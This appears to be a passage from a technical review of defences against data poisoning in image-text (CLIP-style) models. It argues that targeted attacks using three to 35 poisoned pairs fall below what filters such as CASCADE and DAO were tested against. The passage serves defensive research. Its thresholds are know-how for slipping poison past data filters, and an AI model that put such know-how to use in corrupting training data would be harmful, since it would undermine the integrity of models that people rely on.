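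Targeted poisoning with a few samples remains hard to rule out. It has no trigger, so searching a model for a trigger or painting over part of a picture does not help. CASCADE needs enough similar poisoned captions to form a recognisable group, and its lowest reported test rate is 0.3% poison, about 9,000 pairs in the full dataset. Carlini and Terzis' smallest attack used three pairs, and Yao and colleagues' attack, which succeeded against RoCLIP, CleanCLIP and SafeCLIP on most targets, used 35 per target picture.

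DAO is the most promising of these filters against targeted poisoning, because a picture with few copies should still look isolated. But Huang and colleagues tested it with about 230 copies of one picture, not with three or 35. A filter that catches 95% of 230 poisoned pairs misses about a dozen, which could be enough for the attack to succeed.
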